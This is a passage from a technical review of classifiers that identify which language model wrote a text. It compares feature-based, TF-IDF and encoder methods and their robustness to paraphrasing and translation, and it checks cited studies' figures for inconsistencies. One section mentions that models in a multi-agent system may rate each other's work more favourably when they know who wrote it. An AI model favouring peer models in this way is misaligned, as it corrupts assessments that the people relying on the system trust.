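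Rosenfeld and Lazebnik trained XGBoost, which could combine dozens of such differences, on the vocabulary measures, tag shares, dependency shares and sentiment of each answer. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the answers into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. They report an average accuracy of 88%, compared with 33% for guessing. Bard was the easiest to recognise, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 94%. GPT-4 had the lowest precision, at 82%.

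### Problems with the 88% figure

The 88% accuracy that Rosenfeld and Lazebnik report doesn't match their other figures. Recall was 82% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4 and 89% for Bard. Each test set had 1,000 answers per chatbot, so overall accuracy should equal average recall, which is 85%. The 88% is the average of a separate "accuracy" for each chatbot (87%, 85% and 92%). They don't define this measure. If they scored each chatbot against the other two combined, recall and precision imply higher accuracies of about 91%, 89% and 94%.

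The precision and recall figures are also inconsistent. Each misclassified answer is a miss for its true source and a false alarm for another chatbot, so total misses must equal total false alarms. The recall figures imply 450 misses among 3,000 answers, but the precision figures imply only about 330 false alarms, so at least one figure must be wrong. The 85% figure seems safer to use, and it is still about 78% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

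The vocabulary figures also contain an error. Rosenfeld and Lazebnik follow Guo and colleagues in defining density as

D = 100V / (L × N)

where V is the number of distinct words in all the answers, L the average length of an answer and N the number of answers. For GPT-3.5 on finance, they report 20,974 distinct words, an average length of 208.13 words and a density of 2.49. With 1,000 answers the density should be 10.1. A density of 2.49 would need about 4,050 answers, which is close to the 3,933 finance questions in the whole of HC3. The same calculation gives about 1,190 answers for general knowledge, where HC3 has 1,187 questions, and about 16,900 for Reddit, where it has 17,112. So this part of the analysis seems to cover roughly the full datasets and not samples of 1,000.

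That error doesn't necessarily affect the classifier, which works on one answer at a time. But for a single answer (N = 1), density is the type-token ratio as a percentage, which falls as answers get longer. The classifier also used word count directly. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5's answers averaged 143 words, GPT-4's 88 and Bard's 66. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from length, which a user can change by asking for a shorter answer.

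Nouns and adjectives make up about 70% of GPT-3.5's tags, which is unusual for English prose. Determiners, like conjunctions, make up a smaller share of its tags than of its dependency relations (1.6% versus 8.8%). Rosenfeld and Lazebnik may have removed very common words before tagging, which would explain these figures, but they don't mention doing so. If they did, the 30.4% for singular nouns is a share of the remaining words and would be much lower in the full text.

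A more serious doubt is that Bard's answers may have been processed differently from the rest, in which case the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the processing. Passive subjects make up 1.1% of the dependency relations in Bard's answers and passive auxiliaries 0%, although a clause like "the task was done" has one of each ("task" and "was"). Bard's answers also have twice as many conjunctions as joined words, although a phrase like "bread and butter" has one of each ("and" and "butter"). Each sentence has one root, so a root share of 2.1% means that Bard's sentences averaged 49 tokens, about twice as many as the GPT models' sentences. Bullet points without full stops could explain the long sentences, but not the missing auxiliaries.

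The data has two smaller problems. HC3 has only 842 computer-science questions, so a sample of 1,000 would have to repeat some, and an identical GPT-3.5 answer could then appear in both training and testing. Guo and colleagues added "Explain like I'm five" to the Reddit questions they gave ChatGPT, but Rosenfeld and Lazebnik don't mention whether they did the same for GPT-4 and Bard. If they didn't, GPT-3.5's Reddit answers would differ from the others because of the prompt.

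None of this makes it likely that the three chatbots were indistinguishable, because other teams reached similar accuracy with the same kind of classifier on different texts.

### Which features help most

Kumarage and Liu (2023), in *Neural Authorship Attribution*, compared several kinds of features on the same texts. They gave each model 1,000 headlines from CNN and the Washington Post and asked it to write a news article for each headline. They mention six models but name only five: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 1, Llama 2 and GPT-NeoX, an older open model. They computed 60 features from each article, including function words, parts of speech, passive verbs, punctuation and paragraph length.

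They split the attribution into three steps. The first was to determine whether an article came from a proprietary model (either GPT) or an open one. The second was to distinguish between the two GPT models, and the third was to distinguish among the three open models. The table gives the average F-score for four classifiers at each step.

| Classifier | Proprietary or open | Which GPT model | Which open model |
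|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on word counts | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost on the 60 features | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa combined with the 60 features | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The 60 features did far better than word counts. A likely reason is that all the models wrote about the same headlines, so many of the words depended more on the news story than on the model. The features also came close to RoBERTa, which takes the text itself as input. The test set for the two GPT models had only about 200 articles, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.93 could be due to chance. The combined classifier scored highest at every step, which suggests that the features captured something RoBERTa missed. Encoders of this type can do much better with larger training sets, and Sun and colleagues reached 97.1% on five chatbots this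 way.

An error at any step makes the final answer wrong, so the overall accuracy is lower than the scores for the separate steps. If the F-scores are close to accuracies, classifiers using the 60 features would identify the right model about 86% of the time for the GPT models and 73% for the open ones, or 78% overall. Random guessing among five models would be right 20% of the time.

Kumarage and Liu also measured how much each feature contributed to distinguishing proprietary models from open ones. The number of prepositions contributed most, followed by the number of words that occurred only once and the variation in paragraph length. But when Llama 2 was the only open model, performance fell by an average of 7.4%. Llama 2's style was closer to that of the GPT models, so the classifier had probably learned to separate older models from newer ones as well as open from proprietary.

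Rosenfeld and Lazebnik's ranking of features is harder to interpret. Singular nouns and proper nouns ranked highest, as the averages might suggest. Positive sentiment came third, although the chatbots hardly differed in sentiment. Sentiment may help only in combination with other features. But the ranking measures how much each feature improved the trees during training, so a feature can also rank high by fitting chance patterns in the training texts.

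McGovern and colleagues counted n-grams rather than choosing individual features. Their n-grams were runs of two to five characters, words or part-of-speech tags, and they kept at most 2,000 of each kind. On texts of about 300 to 500 words, their classifier reached an average F1 of 0.94 when the possible sources were human writers, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, and 0.91 when they were human writers, ChatGPT and Claude. They attribute the first set of texts to a collection called Ghostbuster and the second to one called OUTFOX, but they seem to have swapped the names, since they describe Ghostbuster as containing Claude's texts and OUTFOX as containing Flan-T5's.

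McGovern and colleagues also compared the three kinds of n-gram, though only for detection. In separating texts by the open model GPT-J from human texts on many subjects, character n-grams alone reached an F1 of 0.96, tag n-grams 0.88 and word n-grams 0.77. Combining all three gave 0.95, no better than character n-grams alone. McGovern and colleagues suggest that character n-grams capture the word pieces from which a model builds its text. Character n-grams also include punctuation, spacing and word endings, which a purely grammatical feature set would leave out.

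Hand-chosen and n-gram features don't work for every model. On texts from a model by the company Cohere, McGovern and colleagues' n-gram classifier separated machine from human writing only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The same type of classifier reached 78% with features from BERT, another pretrained language model. They also ran machine-written essays through DIPPER, a program that paraphrases text. The F1 for detection fell from 0.99 to 0.76 with n-grams and to 0.85 with BERT features. Paraphrasing replaces many of the character and word sequences that the n-gram classifier relies on.

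*Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) describes a similar limit for attribution, concluding that some differences between models are too subtle for its features to capture. It trained two simple classifiers on 87 features from NELA, a framework that measures style, complexity, bias, emotion, moral language and references to events. GPT-3.5, its predecessor text-davinci-003, and the open models Vicuna and Alpaca had very similar profiles. GPT-4 stood out mainly for its length, at nearly 300 words per text, and for using more opinion words.

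### Overlap between training and test texts

Rosenfeld and Lazebnik gave every fold the same mix of the five datasets, so the classifier was always tested on subjects it had trained on. Their accuracy of 85% or 88% applies to new answers on those subjects, and it could be lower on others, such as law.

McGovern and colleagues used the same five HC3 datasets to test how well a classifier handles a new subject, though only for telling ChatGPT from people. They trained the classifier on four datasets and tested it on the fifth. The average F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.985 when training included all five. F1 fell only from 0.996 to 0.941 for medicine, but from 0.957 to 0.739 for computer science. Attribution could suffer a similar loss, because the texts and the type of classifier are much the same.

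They found no significant loss on new text types in Deepfake, a larger collection with ten types of text and 27 models from seven families. They based this on overlapping confidence intervals for familiar and new text types, but two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. Still, the contrast with HC3 suggests that the effect depends on the collection. A classifier may learn more about general habits from ten varied types of text than from four sets of questions.

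McGovern and colleagues also used Deepfake to compare the effect of a new type of text with that of a new model family. In seven trials, they trained a classifier to tell one model's texts from human ones. When they tested it on texts from the same model family but of a type absent from training, the share of machine texts it caught fell by only 0.01 on average. When they kept the text types the same but switched to a different family, that share fell by 0.62. The classifier had evidently learned features of one family's writing that carried over to new types of text.

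This is more encouraging for identifying a model's family than for identifying the exact model. For example, Llama's 13-, 30- and 65-billion-parameter versions had nearly the same pattern of tag shares. McGovern and colleagues measured how far each model's tag shares were from those of human writers, on a scale where 0 means identical. The three Llama models scored between 0.053 and 0.056. Some families vary more, and different sizes of Meta's older OPT model ranged from 0.048 to 0.162.

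Overlap can also occur within a subject, when several answers to the same question are divided between training and test sets. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, measured how much this kind of overlap helps. In the system studied, several models act as advocates and assess political statements. The system hides their names because models may treat each other's work more favourably when they know who wrote it. Dietrich asked whether the models could still be identified by their style.

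Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 statements five times. A fifth class, labelled "unknown", combined texts from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. There were 1,375 texts in total, and all the models had the same instructions. Dietrich fine-tuned T5-base, a small pretrained language model, to classify the texts directly, without separate grammatical features. Claude predicted most of the training labels, and 99.6% of those predictions were right.

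Dietrich split the texts into training and test sets in two ways. One split allowed different analyses of the same statement to appear in both sets, while the other kept all the analyses of a statement in the same set. The table shows the macro-F1 for different amounts of training data.

| Training texts | Statements shared | Statements kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| About 220 | 0.941 | 0.866 |
| About 440 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
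| About 660 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| About 880 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

With 220 training texts, using the same statements in the training and test sets raised the score by 0.075. With 440 or more, it made almost no difference, even though using different statements roughly doubled the distance in vocabulary between each test text and the most similar training text. On 24 new statements, the classifier still scored 0.978. It identified Claude and Mistral perfectly, while Gemini had the lowest F1, at 0.945. Dietrich suggests that Gemini's style varies more with the subject.

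The high scores are probably due in large part to the narrow task. Every text was a political analysis written to the same instructions, and the models ran at a low temperature, which makes their word choices less varied. Earlier work on the same system had found that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost without variation. A classifier that learns such a phrase can recognise GPT-5.2's analysis of any new statement, but the phrase would not help it recognise a recipe or an email by the same model.

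A fifth of Dietrich's training data consisted of texts from Qwen and Llama, labelled "unknown". The classifier had therefore learned how those two models write, and its F1 of 0.951 on the "unknown" class does not measure how well it would handle a model it had never seen, although Dietrich also presents the class as a test of this.

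## Word-frequency models and fine-tuned encoders: accuracy and where the signal lies

Word-frequency models count the words themselves, which grammatical features leave out, and give each one a weight. Fine-tuned encoders take in the whole text, including word order and layout. Sun and colleagues applied both methods to answers from the same five chatbots, then removed or rewrote parts of the answers to find out what the classifiers relied on.

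### TF-IDF with logistic regression

A word-frequency model has one feature for every word in the training texts, and often one for every pair of neighbouring words. With raw counts, words like "the" would have by far the largest values. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) reduces them. In scikit-learn's default version, the value of a word w in a text d is

tf-idf(w, d) = c(w, d) × [ln((1 + N) / (1 + n(w))) + 1]

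where c(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d, N is the number of training texts, and n(w) is the number of training texts that contain w.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,500 of 50,000 training answers contain "certainly". The part in square brackets is then ln(20) + 1, or 4.0, so an answer that uses "certainly" once has a value of 4.0 for that word. If 49,500 answers contain "the", the part in brackets is 1.01, and an answer that uses "the" ten times has a value of 10.1 for it. The software then divides all of an answer's values by one number, chosen so that the squares of the results add up to 1. This stops long answers from having larger values than short ones. If that number is 20, the final values are 0.20 for "certainly" and 0.51 for "the".

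Many textbooks leave out the 1 at the end of the formula. Without it, the bracket for "the" would be 0.01, so the word would count for almost nothing. That suits a search engine, but common words help to tell models apart. Sun and colleagues found that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chatbots.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) uses another variant, which limits the effect of repetition by replacing each count c with 1 + ln c. Ten occurrences then count as 3.3, and the 308 occurrences of "Deborah" in the Llama text would count as 6.7.

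Logistic regression turns these values into a score for each candidate model m:

s(m) = b(m) + Σ β(m, w) × x(w)

Here x(w) is the TF-IDF value of word w, β(m, w) is the weight the classifier learned for word w and model m, and b(m) is a constant for each model. The scores become probabilities as they do with gradient-boosted trees. Suppose the weight of "certainly" is 6 for ChatGPT and −2 for Claude. A TF-IDF value of 0.20 then adds 1.2 to ChatGPT's score and subtracts 0.4 from Claude's. The difference of 1.6 multiplies the odds of ChatGPT against Claude by e^1.6, or about five.

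Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right answers. It also penalises large weights, because a classifier with tens of thousands of features could otherwise memorise the training texts by their rarest words, such as a name that occurs in only one text.

Logistic regression adds up the evidence from each word separately, so unlike a decision tree, it can't learn that a word matters only in combination with another. But its weights are easy to inspect. In Sun and colleagues' classifier, the words and phrases with the largest weights included "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "here", "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Most of these terms begin or link sentences and could occur in an answer on any subject.

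### How an encoder learns to name the source

A word count treats "here" the same way in "Here are five tips" and in "the museum here". An encoder can distinguish the two uses. It splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Its layers then adjust each vector based on the other tokens, so that the vector for "here" reflects its position and its neighbours.

Sun and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in an answer to get a single vector h. They then added a classification layer, which computes the candidates' scores as

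s = Wh + b

where W is a table of weights with one row for each candidate. This is logistic regression again, but on the encoder's numbers instead of word counts.

For each training answer, the software calculates a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave the true source. The loss is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.3 if p is 10%. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. This changes the encoder as well as the classification layer, so the encoder's vectors gradually come to represent the habits that distinguish the candidates.

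Modarres and colleagues left an OpenAI encoder unchanged and trained only the last layer. They identified the right model among eight for 66.0% of texts, compared with 80.1% for TF-IDF on the same texts. Developers design such encoders mainly to represent what a text is about, and answers to the same prompt are largely about the same thing, which is probably why fine-tuning helps so much.

The best encoder in the five-chatbot study was LLM2vec, a large text-generating model converted into an encoder. Adjusting all of its weights would take a lot of computing resources, so the team used LoRA, which leaves each of the model's weight matrices unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices. Training adjusts only these narrow matrices. With the team's settings, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would need about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

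### Accuracy on five chatbots

Sun and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 between 28 November 2024 and 6 February 2025. They gave all five chatbots the same prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of mostly synthetic dialogues. They used 1,000 of each chatbot's 11,000 answers for validation, and the encoders used only the first 512 tokens of each answer.

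The team also tested two groups of smaller open models. In the first, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral answered UltraChat prompts. In the second, the base versions of the same four models continued passages from web pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Five chatbots | Four tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2vec | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
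| GPT-2 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 80.2 |
| BERT | 91.1 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| ELMo | 90.8 | 91.0 | 69.8 |
| T5 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 67.9 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 85.5 | 83.7 | not reported |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

On the 5,000 validation answers from the five chatbots, these accuracies correspond to about 725 errors for TF-IDF, 445 for BERT and 145 for LLM2vec. With that many answers, chance would rarely shift an accuracy by more than one percentage point, so it doesn't explain LLM2vec's lead. The team tried eight learning rates for each of the four smaller encoders. If they chose the rate with the best validation score, the accuracies reported for those encoders are slightly too high, and LLM2vec's true lead over them is slightly larger.

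In tests with only two chatbots, LLM2vec was least accurate at telling ChatGPT from DeepSeek (97.2%) and most accurate at telling Gemini from DeepSeek (99.9%).

Such high scores are possible because two answers to the same prompt share more words when they come from the same chatbot. On a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary, the team measured an average overlap of 0.66 between answers from the same chatbot and 0.50 between answers from different ones.

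Modarres and colleagues tested TF-IDF on eight mostly newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. They used character sequences as well as words and word pairs, and had only 799 answers per model, with about 640 available for training at a time. Accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 85.5% in the older study of five chatbots, but chance was only 12.5% with eight models. By the rough rule for pairs, these results correspond to 96.9% accuracy against each rival model in the newer study and 96.2% in the older one. Simple word statistics therefore seem to separate these newer models at least as well as the older ones.

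A classifier using part-of-speech sequences and vocabulary measures reached only 60.7% on the same texts. This reverses the ranking that Kumarage and Liu found on news articles, perhaps because these prompts were open-ended and allowed more choice of words than a news headline does. Combining all the features with the frozen encoder's vectors raised accuracy to 81.4%, barely more than TF-IDF alone.

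### Text length and amount of training data

Sun and colleagues reached about 50% accuracy from the first token alone for both the chatbots and the small tuned models. Chatbots tend to open their answers in set ways, such as ChatGPT's "Certainly". The base models' openings were much more similar to each other, and mostly began with common words such as "the" and "of". Accuracy rose as the encoder received more of the answer and began to level off at around 256 tokens (somewhat under 200 English words).

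Stock openings are also easy to delete. Modarres and colleagues tested answers that another model had paraphrased. They had also removed the formatting and punctuation, and cut 15 words from each end of most answers. Accuracy was about 22% on fifty words from the beginning or middle of the remaining text, about 27% on fifty words from the end, and about 50% on all of it. Chance was 12.5%. A short extract from an edited answer is therefore weak evidence, even when the classifier does well on complete answers.

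More training data also helps, but Sun and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 training answers. With only ten, the classifier identified the right one of the four tuned models 40.3% of the time. Chance with four candidates is 25%, though the paper gives it as 20%.

### What the words, their order and the layout contribute

To find out which parts of an answer help identify the model that wrote it, Sun and colleagues altered all the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. If accuracy is high without a certain kind of information, the classifier doesn't need it, and if accuracy is high with only one kind, that kind is enough to identify the source of most answers.

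| Version of the answers | Five chatbots | Four tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Special characters removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Markdown only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

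The first alteration removed punctuation, markdown symbols and extra spaces, leaving only the words in their original order. Accuracy on the chatbots fell by two percentage points. The team then also shuffled the words, which destroys grammar, set phrases and the order of the argument. The classifier still identified 88.9% of the answers correctly from word choice alone.

These results also suggest that most of LLM2vec's advantage over TF-IDF comes from word order. TF-IDF, which ignores layout and all word order beyond pairs, reached 85.5%. On shuffled words, LLM2vec had no more information than TF-IDF and reached 88.9%, only about three points higher. Restoring the word order added another six points, and restoring punctuation and layout added the last two.

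Shuffling the letters, which destroys the words too, lowered accuracy to 39.1%. This is still above the chance level of 20%, even though the five chatbots use each letter at almost the same rate. A shuffled answer keeps roughly its original length, which may account for much of the accuracy above chance.

For the markdown test, the team kept only bold and italic type, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks, and replaced everything else with "xxx". The classifier still matched 73.1% of the chatbots' answers to the right model. Many of Claude's answers had no headings or bold type, while Gemini used more italics than the others. For base models, accuracy was only 38.5%, because they mostly write plain text. This fits the earlier evidence that assistant training creates many of the differences between models.

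The classifier can identify nearly three quarters of the answers from markdown alone, yet removing the markdown and all the punctuation lowers accuracy by only two points, because the different kinds of evidence overlap. An answer that the classifier could recognise by its headings usually contains telltale words as well. Pasting a chatbot's answer into an email as plain text therefore doesn't hide its source, provided that the classifier has trained on plain text. Asking the chatbot to write in plain text does little more to hide it, lowering accuracy on the four tuned models only to 91.4%.

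A weaker classifier loses more accuracy when information is removed from the text. Modarres and colleagues removed information step by step from the answers of their eight models. TF-IDF accuracy fell from 80.1% to 76.3% when they cut the words at each end, to 72.5% when they also removed the formatting, and to 67.8% when they removed capitals and punctuation as well. Their classifier had less training data than LLM2vec and more candidates to choose from, so it probably had less other evidence to use.

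### Paraphrases, translations and summaries

Unlike shuffling, which changes only the order of the words, rewriting replaces many of them but keeps the meaning. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every answer, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in one paragraph. Accuracy was 91.4% on the paraphrases and 91.8% on the translations. They conclude that the meaning of the words reveals more about the source than the exact choice of words.

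This conclusion is probably too strong, because rewriting can preserve much more than the meaning. Chinese has equivalents of "certainly", so a ChatGPT answer translated into Chinese may still open in a distinctive way. A paraphrase can also keep the length, headings and bullet points.

Modarres and colleagues showed how much of this information can survive paraphrasing. One of their classifiers used only 25 counts and ratios for length, layout, punctuation and repetition. It correctly identified the source model for 52.4% of the original answers and 48.1% of the paraphrases, which also came from GPT-4o mini. The team had instructed GPT-4o mini to keep the rough organisation into paragraphs and lists, and to stay within about 15% of the original length. When they removed the layout, punctuation, and opening and closing words from the paraphrases, the classifier's accuracy fell to 23.1%.

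TF-IDF reached 68.2% on the full paraphrases and 53.9% on the stripped ones, still more than four times chance. So the words of a paraphrase carry information about the original model. Some of it may come from the points the answer makes, and some from original words the paraphraser kept.

Summaries isolate the content better than the other rewrites do, because a single paragraph keeps little of the original layout. Accuracy on summaries of the five chatbots' responses was 58.1%, far below the other rewrites but nearly three times the 20% expected by chance. A response that gives detailed background should lead to a different summary from one that lists only the main points.

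Sun and colleagues found a contrast of this kind when they asked a language model to compare 35 pairs of answers by ChatGPT and Claude without telling it which chatbot wrote which. It described ChatGPT's answers as detailed, with a lot of explanation, and Claude's as concise and limited to the essentials. Three other models gave similar descriptions. But the comparison covered style and content together, so it doesn't show how much content alone contributes.

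### Classifiers trained on originals and tested on rewrites

Sun and colleagues reached 91.4% on paraphrases by training the classifier on paraphrased answers, so it had 10,000 examples of how GPT-4o mini rewrites each chatbot's answers. The result shows that a paraphrase still contains information about its source, but a classifier trained only on ordinary chatbot answers can't necessarily use that information. The same caution seems to apply to the paraphrase results by Modarres and colleagues, who recomputed their features for every altered version.

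Suppose one model often writes "moreover" and a paraphraser usually changes this to "in addition". A classifier trained on the original texts relies on "moreover", so it loses that signal after paraphrasing, but one trained on paraphrases can learn that "in addition" now points to the same model.

In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained classifiers on original summaries of financial risks by seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and three versions of Qwen, and tested them on four kinds of rewrite. The first was a translation into another language and back, and the second was a paraphrase by a model from a different family. For the third, a model imitated the style of human-written risk disclosures in company filings. For the fourth, it tried to make the source harder to identify.

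The first three columns of the table show accuracy after training on originals only. The last column shows the character-based classifier's accuracy when its training data also included rewrites of the same kind. Random guessing would give 14.3%.

| Test texts | TF-IDF on words | Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa | TF-IDF on characters | TF-IDF on characters, trained on rewrites too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
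| Original | 98.7 | 96.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7 | 78.7 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Paraphrase | 53.1 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 99.8 |
| Imitation of human filings | 29.0 | 9.4 | 49.0 | 99.3 |
| Deliberate disguise | 46.9 | 48.9 | 44.7 | 99.6 |

The character-based classifier's accuracy on the same kind of paraphrase was 51.0% when it was trained only on originals and 99.8% when its training included paraphrased examples, so the information about the source had survived the paraphrasing almost intact. The fine-tuned encoder, DistilRoBERTa (a small relative of BERT), was no more robust than the word counts. It did worse than guessing on the imitations of human filings, so the rewriting must have pushed many texts towards the wrong models.

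Round-trip translation hurt the word-based classifiers far less than the encoder, which lost 17 points. A likely reason is that translating a text back into its own language restores many of its original words. The encoder may have lost more because it depends more on how the words fit together.

Training on rewritten texts helped even when the classifier had not seen the rewriting method before. When Armstrong trained the character-based classifier on three of the four methods and tested it on the fourth, it scored at least 99.7% on every method except the imitation of human filings, where it scored 83.4%. An investigator who suspects paraphrasing could therefore paraphrase the training texts too. But the scores may be higher than they would be in a real case, because all the texts were about financial risk and all four methods came from the same experiment. Also, if the choice of paraphraser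 depended on which model wrote the original, the classifier could have recognised some sources by their paraphrasers.

A classifier that can decline to answer offers some protection. Armstrong also tested one that returns a set of possible sources instead of a single name, adjusted so that the set should contain the right source for 95% of texts like the originals. For paraphrases, it narrowed the set to one name for only 5.8% of texts, and the name was wrong for 0.3% of all texts. For the imitations of human filings, it gave one name for 54.7% of texts and was wrong for 40.8% of all texts. The protection therefore fails for some kinds of rewriting, with no obvious warning to the user.

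*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023), an older study, found a similar drop on more varied texts. These included news, reviews, stories and scientific abstracts from people and six models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers trained classifiers on half of the original texts and had four programs paraphrase the other half up to three times. The table shows the average macro-F1 after one paraphrase.

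| Paraphraser | Fine-tuned BERT | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| DIPPER | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Pegasus | 0.55 | 0.49 |

BERT clearly led on the original texts but lost that lead under three of the four paraphrasers. Pegasus, which rewrites one sentence at a time, lowered scores the least. Most of the drop came with the first paraphrase. After three rounds with ChatGPT, BERT's score was 0.29, only slightly lower than after one.

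After ChatGPT or PaLM 2 had paraphrased a text, BERT mostly named the paraphraser as the source, which is an error only if the right answer is the original source. On news articles, one round of paraphrasing by ChatGPT lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.26 when the original source was the right answer, but only to 0.65 when ChatGPT was. Tripto and colleagues argue that the choice between these two definitions of authorship should depend on the task. Someone investigating who first produced a false story would want the original source, while someone checking which chatbot a student used to reword an essay would want the paraphraser.

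### Document structure

If paraphrasing removes much of the evidence in a text's wording, its structure might be a more durable clue. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested whether the structure of company blog posts reveals which model wrote them. Madler runs a company that sells a product in this field, but has published the code and feature list.

The study began with 2,250 human posts from 268 company websites, from before ChatGPT's release. A language model turned each post into a brief, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new post from it. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, then answered multiple-choice questions about every post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section and how it ends. Madler removed unreliable questions and those whose answers depended mainly on formatting, leaving 176 questions about structure and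 27 about style.

Gradient-boosted trees used the answers to the 176 structural questions to choose among six sources, the five models and a human author. On posts from companies that were absent from training, they were right 68.6% of the time, against 16.7% by guessing. The F1 scores varied widely:

| Source | F1 |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.62 |
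| Kimi K2.5 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 |

Human texts are easy to identify, which raises the overall figure. The average F1 for the five models alone is 0.63. The models differ from people much more than from each other. They tend to announce the thesis at the start, contrast a modern approach with an outdated one, and restate the thesis at the end. Structure therefore identifies a model less reliably than wording usually does, although the studies of wording used different texts and candidates.

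The features capture more than structure. One question is about the post's length, and GPT-5.4, the easiest model to identify, also wrote the longest posts, averaging 1,541 words compared with Kimi's 1,064. The model that answered the questions was also given the full text, so the wording may have influenced some of its answers.

Madler adapted the method from StoryScope, a study of fiction in which the same kind of classifier reached 68.4% with the same five models. Claude was the easiest of the five to identify in fiction, with an F1 of 0.77, but the hardest in blog posts. A model's structural habits evidently depend on what it is writing, so a classifier trained on stories might work poorly on blog posts.

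Madler also had each model reword its own posts, which changed 73% of their 13-word sequences. The macro-F1 for telling human from machine posts fell only from 97.0% to 96.1%. The test didn't cover identifying which model wrote a post. Rewording could preserve the structural habits that all five models share but remove the subtler differences between them.

### Subjects that models choose for themselves

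When models all receive the same prompt, the subject of a text doesn't help identify which model wrote it, unless the prompt lets the model choose the subject. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models 36 neutral openings such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that normally marks a prompt as a user's message, so the models continued the text. A language model then labelled the subject of each of the 256,000 outputs.

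The four model families clearly preferred certain subjects. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Programming and mathematics together made up 22.7% of Qwen's outputs and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's outputs, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and less than 0.05% of gpt-oss's.

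These shares of subjects allow a rough estimate of attribution accuracy, though they don't measure it directly. If the four families were equally common, a religious text would come from DeepSeek about half the time, compared with 25% for a random text. It would almost certainly not come from gpt-oss. But more than 95% of DeepSeek's outputs were not about religion, so this clue would rarely be available.

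Models also differed within a subject. Kwon and Zou used another model to rate the level of texts on programming. It rated 68.2% of gpt-oss's texts as advanced or expert, compared with 56.4% of DeepSeek's, 35.7% of Qwen's and 27.6% of Llama's. DeepSeek often wrote about Fortran, while Llama and Qwen preferred Python. Qwen got stuck repeating the same text in 10.3% of its outputs, and DeepSeek in 1.9%. When models got stuck, gpt-oss tended to repeat formatting symbols and Qwen tended to repeat phrases such as "let me know".

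In ordinary use, the user chooses the subject and the chat template is applied. When Kwon and Zou gave models the same openings with a template, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss. A model's tendency to write about Fortran or religion is therefore unlikely to help identify the source of a typical chatbot answer. It could be more useful for identifying text produced with little instruction, such as large batches of synthetic training data.

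## Accuracy on new topics, prompts and conversations

Most of the accuracies so far come from tests on the same kinds of request as in the training data. In a real case, the text may be about a subject new to the classifier, answer a prompt that nobody kept, or come from the middle of a long conversation. The subject, the prompt and the earlier conversation all affect how a model writes, so accuracy can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

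### How a classifier learns the topic

When models write about different subjects, a classifier can score well by learning the subjects. If the training texts from model A are all about theatre and those from model B are all about football, the classifier will attribute any new review of a play to A because of words like "stage", whichever model wrote it.

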